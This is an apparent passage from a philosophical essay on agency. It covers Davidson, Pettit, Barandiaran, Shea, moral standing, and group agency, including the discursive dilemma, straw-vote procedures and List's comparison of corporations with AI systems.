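Davidson argued that a creature must communicate with others to have beliefs, and therefore to act for reasons. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you turn the pocket out and find nothing. To be surprised, he held, you must notice a contrast between what you believed and how things are, so you need the idea that a belief can be mistaken. He thought that a creature can acquire this idea only by communicating with others, and that a creature without it has no beliefs. Since he explained action by beliefs and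 desires, such a creature wouldn't act for reasons either.

The weak step in Davidson's argument is from surprise to belief. Surprise in his sense may well require the concept of a mistake, but it doesn't follow that belief does. If the dog picks up the cat's scent near the maple, it will run over and bark up it. It has dropped its earlier representation of where the cat is in response to the evidence, as evidential reliability requires, even if it never thinks "I was wrong".

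Pettit compromises by separating simple agents from reasoning ones. A simple agent's attitudes adjust to the evidence, but it never asks whether they should, as a reasoning agent can. Suppose the woman remembers putting her cup on the table and also remembers putting it in the dishwasher. A well-made robot with two such records might automatically delete the older one. The woman can notice that the memories conflict, wonder which is more trustworthy, and decide to look. Pettit counts both the robot and the woman as agents, but only the woman as a reasoning one.

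Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, draws a related distinction, arguing that people do some things without awareness of reasons and others because they are aware of reasons, and that the two kinds of action need different models of explanation. Dividing actions has an advantage over dividing agents, since the same driver may brake before she has thought about it and then deliberate over which way to turn.

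Davidson could accept Pettit's division and reserve the word "agent" for the reasoning kind, and much of the dispute would then be about how to use the word. But whether creatures without language ever assess their evidence is an empirical question. *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain 2026), a review of Pettit's recent book on conversation and the human mind, describes an experiment that O'Madagain and his colleagues ran with children and great apes. Each saw two pieces of evidence, one after the other, about where a reward was. When the second contradicted the first, three-year-olds went by the second, while the apes tended to look again before they chose.

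Davidson might answer that an ape can hesitate because two clues conflict, without any idea that one of its beliefs is false. The experiment doesn't rule this out. But it makes apes hard to place in Pettit's scheme, because they check their evidence as reasoning agents do, although they can't put the question into words.

### Goals of the system's own

None of these arguments mentions what the agent stands to lose. That is the central idea in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), who require an agent to keep itself in existence and to act by norms that arise from doing so. They set three conditions:

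- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. The chemical reactions in a cell, for example, produce the membrane that holds them together.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its dealings with its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates those dealings by standards that come from its own organisation.

A person's Parkinson's tremor originates in her body but follows no norm of hers, so Barandiaran and colleagues don't count it as agency. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets something its body needs, but the mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

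Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way, and gravity supplies nearly all the energy in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, where S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

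The system and its environment play the same role in the first two equations, since each changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions that govern how they affect each other, such as whether there is solid ground underfoot. In the third equation, which holds only for some period T, the system changes one of those conditions. The diver uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and gravity then pulls her down without further effort from her. The person who slips doesn't change any condition in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so asymmetry depends partly on the model.

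A kitchen robot engineered to have perfect external and internal invariance could meet the asymmetry condition, because it steers itself, but it would fail the other two. Its parts stay together because someone screwed them together. Leaving a spoon on the floor is a failure only by people's standards, since the robot runs just as well in a dirty kitchen.

Barandiaran and colleagues object to the robot because nothing happens to it when it fails. They allow norms that come from outside the individual, such as social norms, if the individual internalises them and its success or failure has some effect on it. Their objection therefore differs slightly from Fulda's, which is that designers gave the guided missile its goal.

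One of their arguments for individuality is a regress. If the robot is a single thing only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must also be a single thing. If that depended on a second observer, we would need a third, and so on. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they conclude that an agent must own its identity instead of having it on loan from an observer. But the regress shows only that not every identity can be on loan, which leaves open whether something with a borrowed identity can be an agent.

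Their condition on norms is more useful because it supplies an independent standard of failure, which Pettit needs but has trouble providing. Without such a standard, a stone could count as an agent that is trying to reach a hilltop and failing because of gravity. A bacterium that swims into poison and dies has failed by a standard that no observer chose.

But people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker may starve herself to death for a cause, and she is as clearly an agent as the woman with her coffee. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that an agent might maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour as well as its metabolism. They can reply that the hunger striker is maintaining her commitments, even though doing so harms her body.

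This reply could also allow robots to count as agents, as its proponents recognise. If the kitchen robot's routines faded without practice and each helped to keep the others going, leaving spoons on the floor would threaten the robot's own organisation, and the robot might qualify. But it is hard to see why having routines that fade would make collecting spoons any more the robot's own goal.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still grounds agency in self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, which would run down without a constant flow of energy and matter. Pettit can treat self-maintenance as one source of purposes among several, but he would then have to accept that a machine with nothing at stake may be more of an agent than a bacterium, whose behaviour is hardly more varied than a sunflower's. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to prefer Barandiaran's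 account, though they may be thinking about whether the machine or the bacterium has a welfare.

### Unity of purpose

A system might have real goals of its own and still not be a single agent. Suppose the kitchen robot contains two control units, one that puts metal objects in the bin and another that takes them out to polish. Each unit copes with chairs, dim light and awkward spoons, but the robot spends all day putting the same spoon in the bin and taking it out again.

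Shea (2025), writing about artificial systems in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realist accounts of agency would miss what is wrong here. On a realist account, representations are internal states whose contents don't depend on how coherent the system's behaviour is. One state could represent the spoon as belonging in the bin while another represents it as due for polishing, and nothing in the account requires the two to fit together. Shea therefore thinks that realists should add coherence to their requirements for agency.

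Behavioural accounts such as Dennett's already require an agent's actions to fit together. An observer who takes the intentional stance ascribes the beliefs and desires that make sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. If the system's actions kept undoing one another, no set of beliefs and desires would predict its behaviour well.

Shea's coherence condition requires an agent to have goals that it can achieve together and to weigh them against each other in a fairly stable way. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' respect. He can have some of both, provided that the weight he gives to each stays fairly stable. Suppose he starts with twenty units of respect and gives up two of them for one extra unit of food. Later that day, he weighs the two differently and gives up one unit of food to regain one unit of respect. He now has as much food as he started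 with and one unit less of respect. After ten such days, he has lost ten units of respect and is no better fed, although each choice suited the weights he had at the time.

Pettit's account does contain the requirement, since he counts consistency among attitudes as one dimension of rationality. Executive reliability also rules out the guest's behaviour if it is extreme enough, because his actions don't tend to achieve his purposes even though he represents the buffet correctly. The robot with two units would try to put the spoon in the bin even if a child were swinging it on a string, whereas a robot that simply wanted to keep the spoon moving could leave it alone. An observer therefore can't get round the reliability condition by attributing that purpose to the robot with two units, despite the definition's permissive phrase "some set of purposes".

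Shea wants an agent to have mechanisms that keep its goals in balance, which Pettit doesn't explicitly require. He thinks systems can be more or less agentive, depending partly on how sophisticated these mechanisms are, and he accepts that human beings are often incoherent. He also argues that more capable systems need such mechanisms more, since a system that can pursue more goals by more means has more ways to undermine its own goals. Pettit could say that any system that stays coherent across many circumstances must have some such mechanism, and leave it to engineers and biologists to find out which.

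Unity of purpose also helps us count agents. Each control unit might pass the invariance test alone, so it may be better to describe the robot as two simple agents that share a set of wheels than as one confused agent. Biologists face a similar choice when they treat an organism as if it had chosen its traits to promote its reproduction. Shea thinks this heuristic also presupposes unity of purpose. Some male fruit flies carry a gene that disables the sperm that lack it. This helps the gene spread but can reduce the fly's fertility, so we can't explain all of the fly's traits as means to one end.

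### Agents that make promises

A dog can have unified purposes and pursue them, but it can't make promises. Pettit calls an agent like this non-personal. A personal agent can also speak for its attitudes, commit itself to others and be held responsible when it doesn't live up to what it said.

His book *The Birth of Ethics* (2018) explains these commitments by the excuses they rule out. If the woman merely reports that she seems to want coffee, and then leaves the cup her husband brings her, she can say either that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. If she avows the desire, by telling him outright that she wants coffee, she gives up the first excuse. If she promises to drink the coffee, she gives up both. She accepts the risk of being left without these excuses because doing so gives her husband more reason to rely on her.

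Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, already distinguishes intentional subjects from personal ones, and argues that certain groups are both. His 2023 paper lists a capacity for commitment separately from the flexible pursuit of purposes, so he doesn't think that flexibly pursuing purposes guarantees a capacity for commitment. The kitchen robot, for example, could pass the invariance test without being able to commit itself to anything.

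*When Minds Converse* (2024) develops the idea into a story about how persons might have emerged. It begins with creatures that can make simple statements to one another and considers what would follow once they started to talk. O'Madagain gives the example of two hunters who disagree about whether the deer are in the valley or on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle this, so each comes under pressure to find evidence for what he says. Pettit argues that such pressures would lead the creatures to form judgements, reason and take a critical attitude to perception, and also to share values, hold one another to them, and treat one another as persons.

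The story is that conversation gave creatures a reason to develop these capacities, not that it directly built them. It therefore avoids Fodor's objection that nobody can learn a word for something they can't already represent. The experiment with apes and children partly supports the story. Three-year-olds were much more likely to check their evidence when another child chose differently than when their own two clues conflicted. But the apes largely ignored a partner's choice and checked when their own clues conflicted, which suggests that judgement can also develop without conversation. It is much harder to imagine how promising could develop without other people.

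### Consciousness and moral standing

The invariance test leaves open whether a system feels anything. It concerns how a system's states respond to evidence, how they lead to action and how stable these relations are. To infer consciousness from these relations, we need a premise that connects them with experience.

Theories of consciousness have different implications for whether an agent is conscious. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information to many specialised processes within a system. If he is right, an agent that pooled all its evidence this way might be conscious, though Pettit doesn't require agents to pool their evidence. On Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, so two machines could behave identically even if only one were conscious.

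Inferring moral standing from agency also requires a premise about interests, since a being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. On that premise, the kitchen robot's agency gives it no claim on us unless it can feel. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), thinks agency might be enough for standing without feeling. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini defended a similar possibility for artificial systems, partly by appealing to theories on which a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) treat "robust agency" as a possible route to moral standing, separate from consciousness. Shea reads their term as requiring real internal representations, which is more than Pettit's pattern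 requires.

Being a person in Pettit's sense doesn't settle the matter either. We can't hold a baby to promises as we can an adult, yet nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to hurt a baby. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) found a similar division when they asked people to compare the minds of characters such as a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, one for experiences such as pain and hunger and one for abilities such as planning and self-control. People were more reluctant to harm characters they rated high in experience, and more willing to punish those they rated high in planning and self-control.

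## Groups of people as a test case

We can check more directly in groups than in individual people whether a pattern stays the same while its realisers change. Nobody can observe all the neuronal states that might realise the woman's desire for coffee, but we can read a committee's minutes, count the votes and ask the members why they voted as they did.

Groups also raise a problem that brains don't, because a group's members are themselves agents. The sceptic about the woman had to replace her wants and beliefs with neurons, but a sceptic about a company can keep the wants and beliefs and ascribe them all to the members. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) quotes Anthony Quinton, who took this view in 1975. He held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean only that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

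### Three consistent voters and an inconsistent group

If Quinton were right, we could find out what a group thinks by counting what its members think. Pettit's 2009 paper uses a budget to show why this fails. Suppose an assembly of three can't borrow money. Unless it raises taxes, it has to pay for more of one kind of spending by cutting the other. Its members vote as follows:

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
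|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's view is consistent. Ana would cut other spending to pay for defence, Ben would do the reverse, and Cara would raise taxes to pay for both. But the majority votes to spend more on everything and to raise no money for it. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma, because the assembly must choose between following the majority on every question and being consistent.

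The problem is rare in an assembly this small. Only one of the eight possible sets of answers is inconsistent, so each of the three members has seven consistent sets to choose from, which makes 343 combinations. Only six of these produce an inconsistent majority, those in which each member rejects a different part of the impossible budget and accepts the rest. If all combinations were equally likely, the problem would arise less than 2 percent of the time. But a real assembly decides many connected questions over the years, so it has many chances to contradict itself.

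The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he had a contractual obligation not to do something and then did it. Judge Adams thinks both are true, Judge Brown thinks only that he had the obligation, and Judge Clark thinks only that he did the act. Each premise has majority support, but most of the judges reject liability.

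List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another voting rule won't solve the problem. As Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, sets out their theorem, no procedure for combining members' views can meet four conditions:

- It accepts any combination of consistent and complete views from the members.
- It always gives the group consistent and complete views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
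- It makes the group's view on each proposition depend only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. (List and Pettit call this systematicity.)

The budget example shows why this holds for three members. In the table, the positions "don't raise taxes", "raise defence spending" and "raise other spending" each have two votes. By the last two conditions, only the number of votes for a position matters, and a given number has the same effect whatever the position. If two votes are enough, the assembly adopts all three positions and contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, the opposite of each position wins with one vote, so one vote must always be enough. Suppose, then, that Ana opposes all three increases, Ben wants to raise taxes for defence alone, and Cara wants to raise taxes for other spending alone. Each of the three positions has one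 vote, so the assembly again adopts them all and contradicts itself.

### The straw-vote procedure

List and Pettit think the best way out is to give up systematicity, so that the assembly's view on one question can depend on its views on others. The simplest way to do this is to let earlier decisions settle later ones, but then whoever writes the agenda can decide the budget. If the assembly votes on taxes and then on defence, it has no money left for other spending, and Ana gets the budget she wanted. If it leaves defence until last, Ben gets his, and if it leaves taxes until last, Cara gets hers.

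Pettit's straw-vote procedure lets the members go back over earlier decisions:

1. The members take a provisional majority vote, or straw vote, on each new proposal.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with what the assembly has already decided.
3. If it is, they adopt it as the assembly's view.
4. If it isn't, they consider the conflicting decisions together and agree on which to reverse.

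Suppose the assembly rejects a tax rise in March and approves more defence spending in June. In September a straw vote favours more spending on everything else, and the members see that they can't afford it. They can remove the conflict by reversing any one of the three results, but each member prefers a different reversal, so someone has to compromise. Suppose Ben decides he would rather pay higher taxes than lose the other spending, and joins Cara. The assembly now favours raising taxes, even though Ana and Ben both still think higher taxes are a bad idea in themselves.

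A group can adopt a view that all its members initially rejected. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit describes workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They should do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these claims, all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has majority support, so a group that reasons from its majority views will make the sacrifice.

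These cases refute Quinton's simple version of individualism, on which a group's attitude is just what all or most of its members think. But as List and Pettit accept, the group's attitudes still supervene on what its members contribute, so the assembly couldn't have reached a different view unless somebody had done something differently.

### Testing the assembly

Suppose a neighbouring country starts to build up its army, or a recession reduces tax revenue. The assembly's members revise their opinions and vote again, and the straw-vote procedure leads them to a budget they can pay for. So the assembly has some external invariance. Without the procedure, it might order warships and hospitals it couldn't afford, and nobody who read its decisions could predict which it would cancel. Pettit uses the word "kinematics" for a group's basis for updating its attitudes as its circumstances change,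 and the beach rescue party had no such basis.

We can assess internal invariance by counting realisers, which here are the combinations of votes that give a proposal a majority. Three voters can vote in eight ways, and four of these give a majority (all three in favour, or any two of them). Five voters can vote in 32 ways, and 16 of these give a majority. With any odd number of voters, half of the possible combinations give a majority. The assembly can therefore favour a proposal regardless of which members support it, as long as a majority do.

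But the three-sensor thermostat also has a count of four out of eight, and it hardly seemed to be an agent. The group's rule, "at least two hands are up", is as short and mechanical as the thermostat's rule, "at least two switches are closed".

The straw-vote procedure allows more variation. The assembly can now favour a tax rise when only one member voted for it, so seven of the eight possible combinations of votes on taxes are compatible with that view. The exception is the combination with nobody in favour. Among three people, a majority for defence spending and a majority for other spending must share a member, and that member would want to raise both without raising taxes. If two members oppose a tax rise and one supports it, we can't tell the assembly's view on taxes from those votes alone.

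This adds few realisers, since the assembly has to repair its decisions in only six of the 343 combinations. More importantly, the realisers no longer share a feature as simple as two raised hands. We could still describe what they share in one sentence: either most members want to raise taxes, or most want each spending increase and the assembly has agreed to pay for both. An assembly that decided only these three questions would therefore be a doubtful agent by the standard that excluded the three-sensor thermostat. A government that also has to follow old treaties, court rulings and forecasts would need a much longer description.

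A long-lived group can also replace its realisers. A company may replace its entire staff over forty years and keep repaying the same loan, much as the mice kept turning the right way after different neurons took over the task. The company's records show who left and who took over their work, so we don't have to infer the replacement from a sample, as we do with neurons.

### The market and the ambulance

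When frost destroys part of a coffee crop, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and growers elsewhere plant more. Strikes and droughts produce a similar response, and this continues as one generation of traders replaces another. The market can look like an agent that aims to match supply to demand.

Pettit excludes the market because its pattern depends on desires its members have independently of it. Buyers want cheap coffee and sellers want high prices. If enough of them stopped caring about prices, the pattern would disappear, and nothing in the market would restore it.

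A company would also collapse if everyone in it stopped caring about their pay. The difference is that a company can act to keep its members' motives in line with its purposes. It can offer a bonus to a clerk who has no interest in its products, or replace him if he stops work. Pettit accepts that beehives and ant colonies also act as agents, although he thinks the insects play their parts more or less mechanically. Bees don't have to intend anything for the hive, but their dispositions are suited to keeping it going. Nothing similar seems to fit people's taste for coffee to the needs of the coffee market.

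The traffic that seems to block an ambulance is an easier case. Whenever the ambulance changes lanes, cars fill the lane ahead, and when it tries a side street, a lorry is unloading there. The cars would have been in much the same places if the driver had been in a bread van, and if a gap had opened in front of her, the traffic wouldn't have moved to close it. The drivers who hear her siren probably want to let her through, even though she may feel that the traffic is trying to stop her.

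Pettit doubts that people could form a group agent as insects do, or as birds might if each simply moved towards food and stayed near its neighbours. He thinks that people must at least knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, though not necessarily gladly or even voluntarily. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still knows that she is helping the company pursue its ends. One of his reasons is that we hold people responsible for what they do in groups and don't treat it as a reflex. That is good evidence about companies and clubs, but it doesn't rule out a group whose members influence one another without noticing.

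### Groups that can answer for themselves

An observer may see a company make only a few important decisions, and its purposes would be hard to infer from those alone. Pettit claims that we recognise human groups as agents mainly through the commitments their spokespersons make. If a spokesperson announces that a bank will refund its customers, we know what to expect before it refunds anybody. If the announcement conflicts with what the bank said last week, we can point that out and ask which statement is true. Pettit calls groups that can take part in such exchanges conversable. They can make commitments and live up to them, as his account of personal agency requires.

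The announcement is good evidence only if the bank has authorised the spokesperson and its staff will act on what she says. Nobody can commit the coffee market to anything, because buyers and sellers have no reason to follow a self-appointed spokesperson.

If one person both makes and announces all of a group's decisions, the group's attitudes may simply be hers. Pettit regards such a group as an agent in a less interesting sense, because we can describe it fully by describing her and the people who obey her. The assembly's voice is different because its members construct it together, and it may express a view that most of them reject.

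Pettit also argues that our interaction with groups helps to create the patterns we find in them. Once the bank has made its announcement, customers demand refunds, journalists repeat its words and a court may enforce them. This gives the bank's managers a reason to make its later actions fit what it said. Praising a thermostat, by contrast, does not change how warm it keeps the room.

The pattern exists partly because people expect it, but this does not by itself show that group agents are fictions. Children also become more reliable partly because adults treat them as people who can keep promises, and nobody concludes that the resulting adults are fictional. Pettit's requirement that an agent be organised within itself poses a harder problem. If a bank kept its word only while a journalist was watching, much of the organisation behind its reliability would lie outside it. Pettit's claim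 is safest where outside pressure has led a group to set up procedures, such as an independent audit, that keep working when nobody outside is paying attention.

The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people, shows why it may matter whether a group is an agent. List recounts that an inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have given its directors more reason to organise it safely. But List warns that we can't infer that a group is responsible just because there is nobody else to blame. If pedestrians are hurt in a freak stampede, the crowd isn't an agent, even if we would like to hold it responsible, because it has no organisation that could respond to blame.

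### Members with plans of their own

Unlike the neurons in a brain, the members of a group have opinions about what the whole should decide. Moen (2021) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that group-agent realists overlook the importance of this difference. Members vote strategically to gain control of the group, and he thinks we can see this only if we eliminate group agents from our explanations.

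The three judges show how this can happen. Suppose the court decides each premise by majority vote and then draws the conclusion. The defendant will be liable, although Judge Brown thinks he shouldn't be. If Brown cares more about the verdict than about the reasoning, he can vote that there was no obligation. Clark also thinks there was none, so the premise fails two to one and the defendant is not held liable. The court officially holds that there was no obligation, although two of its three judges believe there was. In an earlier paper, Moen argues that such voting can lead groups to form false beliefs, and that treating them as agents therefore won't help us explain or predict what they do.

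To understand this decision, we need to know what Brown wanted. Saying that the court followed the evidence about the obligation would mislead us. But one such decision doesn't show that the court isn't an agent, any more than one piece of wishful thinking shows that a person isn't. If strategic voting were so common that the court's views usually didn't reflect the evidence, the court would lack evidential reliability, and Pettit's own test would exclude it. Moen's argument therefore bears more on how many groups pass the test than on whether the test is right. We can find out how often members vote this way, and whether rules such as requiring written reasons discourage it, only by studying particular groups.

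Moen's claim that *only* elimination reveals strategic voting also seems too strong. A doctor can attribute a patient's confusion to a tumour without denying that the patient has beliefs. Similarly, we can attribute one ruling to Brown's scheming and still expect the court to apply it next year, after he has retired.

### Members who keep the group consistent

The straw-vote procedure gives individualists another argument. The assembly is consistent because Ana, Ben and Cara check and repair its decisions. If they do this deliberately, their beliefs and desires seem to leave nothing for the assembly's own attitudes to explain.

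Pettit can reply by appealing to program explanation. The assembly's commitments ensure that one member or another will deal with a conflict. If Ben hadn't noticed in September that the money was missing, Cara would have. An explanation that cites only what Ben did leaves this out.

An individualist can avoid that omission by citing a general fact, for example that every member wants the assembly to be consistent and watches for conflicts. That fact covers Cara as well as Ben, just as a complete neuronal theory covers the states that the woman's brain could have been in but wasn't. Individual-level explanation is therefore sufficient in principle, if it can include everything the members would do and what they know about the assembly's decisions.

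But that explanation still has to include what the assembly has decided. Suppose Ana is also the treasurer. She voted against raising taxes, but she sends out higher tax bills because the assembly decided on the increase. If we knew only the members' opinions about taxes, we would expect two of the three to resist the increase.

Checking its attitudes for consistency doesn't by itself show that the assembly is an agent. The writers of a television serial also keep a character's beliefs and desires consistent between episodes, and the character is still fictional. Unlike the character, the assembly can act on its attitudes. When it changes its mind about defence, it buys ships or cancels them. A complete account of its members would have to describe how evidence changes the assembly's decisions and how those decisions lead to action, so it would include the pattern that Pettit calls agency,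 as the physiologist's sorted list of neuronal states did.

### What a group takes itself to be

Pauer-Studer accepts that group agents exist but thinks that List and Pettit's functional account misses something essential about them. She argues that their account treats a group's procedure for turning attitudes into action like a mechanical device, which we judge by how efficiently it works, whereas we are most interested in the normative self-conception of a court or a church, meaning the principles and values that guide its deliberation. Drawing on the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, she holds that these principles help to constitute the agent and aren't an extra capacity to add later.

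The choice between procedures illustrates her point. The judges could vote on the premises and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict alone. Both procedures avoid the contradiction, and the invariance test doesn't favour either. But a court owes the defendant reasons, which gives it grounds for voting on the premises. Friends choosing a restaurant have no such obligation. To explain why voting on the premises suits a court, we have to say what kind of institution a court is.

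Pauer-Studer goes further and argues that a group must already be an agent before it can choose its procedure. For a robot, the program defines the agent, and if the program fails there is no robot. A group, on her view, has to choose its procedure in a way that shows it does more than respond mechanically to a program. This argument is less convincing, because a group's founders can choose its first procedure as individuals, before the group can act. Once the group exists, it can use that procedure to adopt another.

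She also denies that a purely functional account can describe responsiveness to reasons. Pettit would disagree, but he could accept much of her description of courts and churches, because he separates simple agents from those that reason about their attitudes. A group with no view of what it stands for could still pursue purposes consistently. It would be an agent, but we would have little reason to trust it and perhaps could not hold it to its principles.

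Pauer-Studer denies that a robot is an agent in the full sense. List, by contrast, uses one definition of intentional agency for people, groups, robots and AI systems, and allows that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares corporations with artificial systems. Both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human beings, and both raise the question of who should answer for what they do. List tentatively argues that artificial systems, like corporations, could under certain conditions be responsible moral agents with limited rights. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are capable of moral agency or an arrangement makes someone else liable for what they do. He also thinks that an artificial system might deserve a stronger moral status if it became conscious,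 but regards that as very hypothetical.
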